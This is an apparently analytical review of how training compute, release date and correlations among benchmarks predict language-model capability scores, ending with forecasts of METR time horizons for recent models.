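*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a single regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer. In a nested regression, the share of explained variance credited to each predictor depends on the order in which predictors are added, so the paper uses a Shapley decomposition, which averages each share over every possible order.

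Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Release period and developer together explained another 21%, and the other 47% was specific to the model. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45% and the model-specific share fell to 36%.

The part of capability that compute doesn't explain can be large. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same major developer after adjusting for compute and release period. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as models at the 10th percentile would have done with 41 times the compute. On their fitted curve, that is the difference between scoring 35% and 65%, after correcting for guesses. A buyer who knew only the developer and the compute could not tell two such models apart, but could do so easily with a single inexpensive benchmark.

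They also estimated that shared improvements in method cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three release periods. That averages about 3.5-fold a year, well inside the range from Ho and colleagues. But nearly all of the gain came between the first and second periods, and the estimate for the third is no higher than for the second.

Other researchers have used parameter count instead of compute, since developers publish it more often. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, examined 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning puzzles. Parameter count explained 52% of the variation in scores on the most predictable subtask, which asks for humorous one-letter changes to names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who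 is lying.

Kearns then compared how well model size and results on other tests predict a score. He hid one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the four-fifths of models with the lowest scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top fifth. The average squared error, on a log-odds scale, was 3.56 using size alone and 1.47 using principal components of the other 18 subtasks, the method of Ruan and colleagues. It was 1.16 using a combined model, in which size influences several hidden capabilities and each subtask has its own measurement error.

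The gap between the last two methods wasn't statistically significant, and one subtask accounts for most of it. Without that subtask, the errors are 2.35 for size, 0.99 for the components and 0.89 for the combined model. But size alone did worst on all 19 subtasks, which is good evidence that old scores contain information that model size lacks. The results probably overstate how much old scores would help with an unfamiliar test, because all 19 subtasks belong to one benchmark and use multiple-choice questions.

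Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They estimated one overall effect of log size, then let that effect vary with the benchmark, the architecture, the account that submitted the model, and the kind of tuning. They linked about 40% of the variation to size. To see whether one scaling law could serve for all these settings, they calculated

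reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slopes)

The result was 0.53, so the slope varies between settings by nearly as much as its average. If the slopes follow a bell curve, larger models would do worse than smaller ones in about one setting in seven.

Size had a much steadier effect on an estimate of general ability drawn from all six benchmarks. Among the skills each benchmark measures beyond general ability, Hardy and colleagues found that only the knowledge tested by MMLU-Pro grew strongly with size. Skill at following instructions hardly changed with size but improved a great deal with instruction tuning. Compute or size is therefore a better guide to a model's general ability than to any particular skill.

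| Study | Sample | Predictor | Outcome | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | compute | general capability, within each family | over 90% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models | compute | MMLU-Pro | 32% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models | parameters | 19 BBH subtasks, separately | 12% to 52% |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 models | parameters | six benchmarks | about 40% |

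The studies in the bottom three rows aren't independent evidence, because all three drew mainly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table run by the company Hugging Face until March 2025. Many of its entries are modified copies of somebody else's base model. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 entries to 211 base models. Copies of the same base model have almost the same recorded compute, so compute can't explain why one copy beats another. It would probably explain more of the difference in scores in a sample of base models alone. A regulator watching for new base models can therefore learn more from compute than the table suggests, but compute doesn't help a company choose between copies of the same base model.

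### The best that a compute budget allows

A government worried about misuse may care less about the average model than about the best one that somebody could build from a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this ceiling from about 5,000 existing sets of results and more than 2,000 new ones. They defined it as the score that 98% of models with the same pretraining compute don't exceed, whatever training came afterwards. They left out the very highest scores because outliers are common. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

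ceiling = y₀ + L × logistic(a + b × log₁₀(compute))

They divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the last three each three months long. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against the period that followed. The table gives the ceilings for 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated from all four periods together.

| Benchmark | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | Between periods |
|---|---|---|
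| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | moved somewhat |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 54% | moved most |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | stable |

"Stable" means that the share of later models at or below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test does little to catch ceilings that are too high. A ceiling of 100% on every benchmark would pass, because all models would be at or below it and the error would be exactly two points. Zhang and colleagues also report pinball loss, which penalises a ceiling for being too far above the scores as well as too far below them. By this measure, the curves had about a fifth less error than a flat ceiling that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps predict the ceiling, but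 by less than the word "stable" might suggest.

Better training after pretraining may partly explain why the maths ceiling rose. Base models already scored close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on maths and instruction following, so later training had more room to raise scores on those two. Better pretraining data could also have raised the ceiling, because the curve accounts only for the amount of pretraining compute. In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the maths ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. The MMLU-Pro ceiling for the same size rose from 15% to 52%, though some of that may come from training on more data, which also adds compute.

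As a further check, they tested 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that weren't on the leaderboard. The old ceilings mostly held, with maths again the main exception, which is encouraging for anyone who uses compute to plan for what others might build. They also recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation cost, so keeping the ceilings up to date needn't be expensive. But decision-makers can't tell from a ceiling how far below it a particular model falls, and the ceiling will be too low as soon as someone finds a much better training recipe.

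### Where compute fails at the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 has 2.09, so ranking the two models by compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. At their average slope, the gap of 0.56 corresponds to 28 times the compute. Five months of ordinary efficiency gains, at sixfold a year, would account for only about a factor of two.

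Reinforcement learning after pretraining is probably part of the explanation. The model attempts problems, an automatic checker or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A compute total counts operations used for this the same as operations used for pretraining, but the two may add very different amounts of capability. A slope fitted to LLaMA models can't show how much capability large-scale reinforcement learning adds per unit of compute. In the data from Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

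Reasoning models also use a lot of compute at inference, when they answer questions. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but a user can pay for longer reasoning or more attempts. The hacking tests on GPT-4 Turbo showed that extra attempts can raise a model's success rate without further training. Unlike GPT-5, GPT-4.5 doesn't reason at length before it answers, so some of GPT-5's lead comes from compute that training figures don't include. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on inference compute. With those models included, the overall shares stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on training compute.

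Distillation can also make a model's training compute look too low. Among the major developers in the MMLU-Pro data, the smallest model to score 15% took about 10²³·¹ FLOP early on and only 10²¹·⁴ by the end, a fiftyfold drop. Nvidia made the later model, Minitron 4B, by removing parts of a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. For a model with four billion parameters, 10²¹·⁴ FLOP is enough to train on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Some of the fiftyfold drop therefore comes from not counting that compute. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding distilled models, which makes their slope cleaner but less useful for judging a distilled product.

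For many leading models, outsiders don't have a compute figure at all. Mertens and colleagues filled 16 of the gaps with estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they call substantially uncertain. One of their main conclusions, that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, relies partly on such an estimate. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of their last, and divided the improvement of 2.5 in log-odds among four sources:

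| Source of the improvement | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |

The calculation uses about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. In their regression, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so if the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution would drop to 2.1 and the model-specific penalty would shrink to 0.5. An overestimate of compute could explain the large negative number in the last row, but GPT-4.5 may also have been inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI models, and compute was still the largest source of frontier progress. By contrast, the figures from Ho and colleagues imply that better methods supply more than half of each year's gain at the frontier, about 0.3 units out of 0.55. Their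 data include reasoning models, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

A developer knows its own compute and can correct for most of these problems by counting reinforcement learning separately, adding the compute used to train the parent model, and recording how much computation each answer takes. Outside regulators and customers often can't. Ruan and colleagues could include GPT-4 in their analysis only because their capability scale is based on benchmark scores, not compute. When a model's compute is undisclosed, outsiders have to rely on test results even for a rough idea of its scale.

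## Correlations among benchmarks: how many separate things they measure

An outsider who doesn't know how much compute went into a model can still look up its scores, often on many benchmarks. The table that came with Google's Gemini 3 covered nineteen, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. If all nineteen rank models in much the same order, a regulator could read just one. Otherwise, it has to work out which ones bear on its decision.

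### How closely the rankings agree

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. It included only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the others. Its summary, which is the source of these figures, counts 17 benchmarks, but its description of the method counts 15.

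If scores follow bell curves, two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time when they are from the same category and about 75% of the time when they are not. Someone who had only coding scores would therefore lose surprisingly little accuracy by using them to rank models at maths.

That holds only for a similar mix of models, and Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates inflate the correlations. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The Fiction.liveBench benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

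The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which several of the compute studies above also used. Over all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and MuSR (reasoning about stories) correlate at about +0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation is −0.64, and among those with 14 to 35 billion parameters it is −0.68. Differences in size explain part of the reversal, because large models beat small ones on both benchmarks, but not all of it, because the correlation over the full table is still +0.32 after adjusting for size. A buyer choosing from a shortlist of similar models can therefore face a trade-off that doesn't show up in the full leaderboard.

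### One large component and a small second one

Principal component analysis, which gave Ruan and colleagues their measure of general capability, starts with the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. It then looks for another, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

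share = (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 54% of the variance across twelve benchmarks and 75% across two. Using fewer benchmarks therefore makes a general component look stronger, and shares from different studies aren't directly comparable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the first component explains 90% of the variance, but it uses five benchmarks and 19 models. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), with ten benchmarks and 156 models, attributes 75% of the variance to a single factor.

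In Epoch AI's own data, the first component, which is what people usually mean by general capability, accounts for about half the variance. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores with estimates from similar models. The component's main weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems.

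Epoch AI compared each of the other components with the components of random data of the same shape to see whether any were real. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced maths. The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all OpenAI models.

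The general component is closely related to the baseline predictors. In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), it had a rank correlation of 0.965 with training compute among the base models analysed. Kearns expected the first component found by Ruan and colleagues to be largely a proxy for model size. For commercial models with undisclosed compute, release date can be used instead. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot in which 96 model settings had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty interval for the change ran from a small rise to a drop of 33 percentage points.

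Zhu also tested what the scores add beyond the date. Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that need several tools. Zhu hid the scores on each of these four in turn and predicted them from other information, always for model settings that had not been used to fit the prediction.

| Predictors | R² on the hidden economic benchmark |
|---|---|
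| Release timing and scale | 0.46 |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 0.77 |
| Three factors from the other eleven scores | 0.81 |
| The three factors plus other facts about the model | 0.80 |

Adding existing scores to release timing and scale improved predictions a great deal, and splitting those scores into three factors improved them a little more. The second gain is fragile, because it reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods instead of linear ones, though the tree methods fitted worse overall. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, so the table can't show how well academic tests alone would predict professional work.

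### One deep ability, or many bought at once

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, performance on tasks that look unrelated depends on a single ability, so a developer that improves it makes its model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

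Suppose a company's last three models scored 30%, 50% and 70% at maths and 35%, 55% and 75% at coding. One underlying ability could have raised both scores, or the company could have improved each skill separately by hiring mathematicians and programmers every year to write new training problems. The correlation is perfect in both cases, so nobody could tell from the scores which explanation is true. Telling them apart would require scores from a developer that worked on one skill and left the other alone.

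Claude is a rough example. Anthropic has concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world and the heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though even that spending might produce skills that carry over widely. In the train-before-test experiment, practice on each benchmark brought rankings closer together, which suggests a mixture of shared potential and differences created by training data.

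Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that hasn't leaked into their training data and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks that top models do badly on also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of test.

The answer matters to regulators. If the correlation among benchmarks is deep, a model could hardly become good at designing weapons without also scoring higher on the general index, so the index would give some warning. If the correlation is contingent, someone could pay to train a model in that skill alone, and the index would barely move.

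### Separate indices for software and mathematics

Epoch AI now publishes versions of its capability index for single domains, which it describes in *Domain-specific ECI*. Each version keeps the general index's difficulty and slope for every benchmark, and refits each model's capability using only its scores in that domain. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths tests as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well than that model on other tests. The cybersecurity version needed extra benchmarks.

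Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies this to Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the maths index. The maths gap may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores.

A model needs scores on only two benchmarks to get a domain index, so some of these values are noisy. The domain indices also can't show whether AI is improving faster at software than at maths, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

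### Effective dimension

Sha and Zhao boil a set of correlations down to one number, the effective dimension. It takes each principal component's share of the variance and computes

effective dimension = 1/(sum of the squared shares)

The result is 6 if six components each account for a sixth of the variance, and 1 if a single component accounts for all of it. On the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first component accounts for about 76%. If the other five split the rest evenly, the result would be 1/(0.76² + 5 × 0.048²), or about 1.7. The actual value across 4,576 models is 1.66.

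MMLU-Pro was the redundant benchmark. Its scores correlate at 0.96 with those on the BBH puzzles, and removing it changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, the instruction-following test, changed it by 0.30, the largest change among the six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao call IFEval the only irreplaceable one.

Even so, dropping the redundant test, MMLU-Pro, from the average moved the leading model to fourth place and shifted 1,477 models, nearly a third of the table, by more than 100 places. Thousands of models have similar averages, so tiny differences can reorder them. The overall leader ranked only 441st on MATH. A company that needs a model for maths would do better to look at the MATH scores than to adjust the weights in the average.

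A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how many things it measures. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but model rankings on pairs of subjects correlate at 0.95 on average, and those on maths and physics at 0.99. BigCodeBench covers only practical programming, yet it has an effective dimension of 29. Sha and Zhao warn that raw values like this run high on tests marked right or wrong. Only about eight of BigCodeBench's components could be distinguished from shuffled data, and no more than two or three reappeared reliably when they split the models into halves.

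Effective dimension also varies with the strength of the models. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and recalculated effective dimension for 500 models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the best models come from developers with different priorities, some training for reasoning and others for knowledge or following instructions. Release decisions usually concern models near the top, where the separate scores may hold more information than the figure for the whole leaderboard suggests. However, the models all came from a public leaderboard that closed in early 2025, and commercial models might not show the same pattern.

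### Distinct or merely noisy

A benchmark that the others can't predict may measure something new, or it may just be unreliable. Random errors raise the effective dimension just as a new skill would. This problem arises in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026), which covers 51 models and 12 benchmarks of the spatial understanding a robot needs. The paper predicted models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other eleven, leaving out one model at a time. The R² ranged from 0.73 for Where2Place, which asks a model to point to a location in an image, to 0.32 for RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes.

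Navasardyan and Davtyan read the low figure as a sign of distinct information but concede that noise could also produce it. Their data allow a partial check. RealWorldQA has 765 questions, and the average model gets 68% of them right. With that many questions, luck would move a score by about 1.7 points, whereas the models' scores typically differ from the average by 9. Luck therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variance. The rest of the unexplained variance still may not reflect a distinct skill, because developers reported most of the scores themselves and may have used different prompts and settings. Measuring that error would require repeating the tests under varied conditions.

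The study also estimated how much of the agreement among spatial benchmarks came from general capability. It built a general score from nine unrelated tests of language and vision, then removed that score's influence from each spatial benchmark. The average correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.25. Two benchmarks that both ask for pointing still correlated at 0.80, so they measure much the same thing. A developer can use this kind of analysis to decide which of two overlapping tests to drop, and to see which tests agree only because strong models do well at everything.

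### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Many benchmarks claim to measure safety instead of capability. Ren and colleagues checked that claim in 2024. They calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety tests. They did the same with training compute, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour in this selection of their results:

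| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising right and wrong) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench (helpful conversation) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment of groups) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs (avoiding stereotypes) | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| GCG (resisting computer-generated jailbreaks) | −0.28 | −0.09 |
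| Sycophancy (not echoing the user's views) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and about half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its score on those safety benchmarks just by training a larger model and then advertise the increase as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

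The table also suggests which tests are worth paying for. Ranking these models by training compute gave almost the same order as ranking them by their scores on WMDP's test of hazardous biological knowledge, so the test added little to the ranking, at least among models of very different sizes. Compute barely predicted resistance to jailbreaks, so that has to be tested directly. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. With only 21 to 26 models, correlations weaker than about 0.4 are hard to tell from zero.

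Small samples caused the same problem in a later study of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks among seven models, suggesting a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

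The scoring rule can also determine whether a test tracks capability. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in that study, models read records of what agents did and judge whether each was unsafe. A score that weights unsafe and harmless records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that models correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge's official score has a worse defect, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models. Wang and colleagues also tested for incremental validity and found that, after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA, none of three safety scores significantly predicted success on a customer-service task. With about 20 models, however, they could reliably detect only partial correlations above roughly 0.6.

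*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider set of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Scores on capability tests with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often correlated as strongly as scores on tests with the same label. Safety tests often correlated only weakly even when they shared a label. A company could therefore drop some of its capability tests and lose little information, but it can't assume that one bias benchmark can replace another.

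BBQ, for example, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions, and some versions include enough context to settle the answer. In data from Ren and colleagues, the version with that context had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and the ambiguous version had one of −0.37. Desai and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model, so buyers may mistake another measure of reasoning for a measure of bias.

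### The informative life of a benchmark

A benchmark separates models only when their scores are well away from both ends of the scale. How quickly it loses this ability near the ends can be calculated from the formula behind Epoch AI's index. On a test of 100 independent questions with ARC-AGI's difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21, chance moves the score of a model with true success rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/100). Dividing that by the steepness at p of the curve relating capability to score gives the error in the capability estimate.

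| True success rate | Model's ECI | Typical error in the score | Typical error in the estimated ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 123.5 | 1 point | 4.8 |
| 10% | 134.9 | 3 points | 1.6 |
| 50% | 145.4 | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 90% | 155.9 | 3 points | 1.6 |
| 99% | 167.3 | 1 point | 4.8 |

Scores near 0% or 100% are the least informative about capability, even though they hardly change between runs. At 99%, the test would need about 2,500 questions to place a model as accurately as 100 questions do at 50%. A score of exactly zero is even less informative because it only sets an upper limit. A model that fails all 100 questions could have a true success rate of up to about 3%, so its ECI could be anywhere below 129. Real progress can therefore go undetected while scores stay at zero, as in the earlier ten-step example.

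The effective dimension of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, fell by 28% as the average success rate of the agents that companies submitted rose from 25% to 66%. When Sha and Zhao looked only at the 70 tasks on which results had stayed about as varied as before, the decline disappeared, so it came at least partly from tasks that had become too easy to distinguish between agents. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues which found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks had saturated, and that older ones had done so more often.

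The slope largely determines how long a test stays useful. Models go from scoring 10% to 90% over a range of 4.39/slope, which is 21 ECI points for ARC-AGI and 55 for WeirdML, the flatter test in the earlier example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 with an ECI of 130, and GPT-5 in August 2025 with 150. At that pace, leading models would cross ARC-AGI's range in about 15 months and WeirdML's in a little over three years. Two models give only a rough estimate of the pace, but steeper tests need replacing sooner whatever the exact pace is.

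Scores at the bottom or top of a benchmark's range can still settle a decision. If a developer would withhold a model only if it solved at least half of a set of hacking tasks, a score of zero is reason enough to release it, provided the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. But a zero doesn't show how close the model came to solving the tasks, so it doesn't help forecast whether the next model will reach the threshold.

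## Forecasts made before the results were known

When a developer fits a line to past models' scores, a high R² shows that the line describes results the developer already had. The developer used those results to set the line's constants and may have tried several formulas before choosing one. A forecast recorded before the test can't be adjusted in either way to fit the new result. If the developer predicts 70% and the model scores 74%, the developer has learned of a four-point difference by running the test, apart from random error in the score. If the model had scored 70%, the test would only have confirmed the forecast.

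A backtest, in which the analyst sets aside later results and forecasts them from earlier ones, comes close to a forecast made before the results were known. But the analyst still knows the later results when choosing which methods to try.

### Six routes from compute or date to a score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six forecasting methods, then used one to make forecasts for early 2026.

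Each method starts from training compute or release date. It either predicts the benchmark score directly or first predicts a measure of general ability. One such measure is the first principal component of a model's scores on other benchmarks. Another is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The route from date through Elo has two fitted steps:

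Elo = c × date + d

score = logistic(e × Elo + f)

They fitted the S-shaped curve to all models but the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten.

For the backtest, they sorted 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four groups by release date and forecast each group from the older ones. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points averaged over six benchmarks, were:

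| Route | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the two best results. But when Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all the models instead of just the frontier, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using release date. This is probably because small and large models released in the same month differ in compute but not in date, while at the frontier the date also reflects improvements in method. Using each model's actual scores on the other benchmarks reduced the error to 6.8 points, so testing a new model on old benchmarks removed about a third of the error left by compute alone.

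These figures are rough, because each group contained few frontier models and some forecasts reached only two months ahead.

For the real forecasts, they predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. The principal component had done slightly better, but Elo ratings existed for almost every public frontier model, while most developers no longer published training compute. They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best public one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple scaffold solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62% for the best public scaffold.

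| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Date of reaching a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

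Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. This was six points below the forecast for the best set-up, a smaller error than the 9.5 points typical of the backtest. But chance would typically move a score of 81% on 500 tasks by only 1.8 points, so the test still gave Anthropic information that the trend had not.

The evidence on RE-Bench is less direct, because METR uses its five tasks in the time-horizon suite and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared two Anthropic models on four of those tasks. Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, depending on the task, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed between 86% and 100%. These pass rates can't be compared with the forecast score of 0.73, but a smooth trend line through release dates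 would hardly have predicted so large a jump so quickly.

### Predicting the time horizon from other scores

METR needs a week or two to measure a time horizon, so a developer might prefer to estimate the horizon from benchmarks it has already run. Ho and colleagues tested this approach on models that had both a capability score and a METR time horizon. They fitted a line to a random 60% of the models and used it to predict the logarithm of the horizon for the rest.

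The capability index predicted the held-out horizons with an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, had an R² of 0.75 by itself. FrontierMath's was 0.97, but on only about ten models. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had too few models in common with the horizon data to test, and the median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. That result is odd for a software benchmark and shows how unstable these small comparisons are.

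The fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

A capability gain of 0.19 therefore doubles the horizon. That is about 4.5 points on the ECI, close to the rule of thumb in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which is about five ECI points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. Here is what the formula gives for three models, next to what METR first measured:

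| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's first measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 80 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The formula puts o3 far ahead of Opus 4, but METR found them almost level. This fits the earlier finding that Claude models do better at software than their general scores suggest. The formula overestimated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which METR measured at 39 minutes. The forum user tdko commented that this was worse than they had expected from such a good model. A developer relying on general ability would have overestimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's software skills and underestimated Opus 4's by roughly a factor of two.

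Ho and colleagues also split their models at random instead of by date, so later models helped to predict earlier ones. Some of the fit may come from both measures rising over time. When they extrapolated the index itself from September 2024, the projection was slightly too low for the following year's models, probably because reasoning models arrived around then.

A model's time horizon on software tasks is also a poor guide to its level of skill in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were growing at similar rates. Within METR's own suite, however, the percentage of tasks a model solved was usually enough to estimate its horizon to within 25%.

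### Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a forecaster outside METR tried to predict the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published them. The forecaster first asked Twitter followers, whose answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex.

The forecaster then added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, refitted it on ten difficult ones, and used eight recent models to fit a line predicting horizons from the new index. The line predicted a horizon close to the crowd's forecast for Codex and a much higher one for Opus, mainly because Opus had an exceptional score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The two companies had published scores for different benchmarks, with only one in common, and the forecaster suspected both of picking flattering ones. The forecaster therefore guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

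Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores. When the forecaster added them, the fit's estimated difficulty fell for ARC-AGI-2 and rose for SWE-Bench Pro, a software test. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had new scores.

METR published its measurements on 20 February, estimating time horizons of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and, as Aigazine reported, about 6.5 hours for Codex. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep curves and so overstated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%.

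| Model | Crowd | Forecaster's guess | METR in February | METR after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 h | 8.7 h | 14.5 h | 12.0 h |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 h | 8.25 h | 6.5 h | 5.2 h or more |

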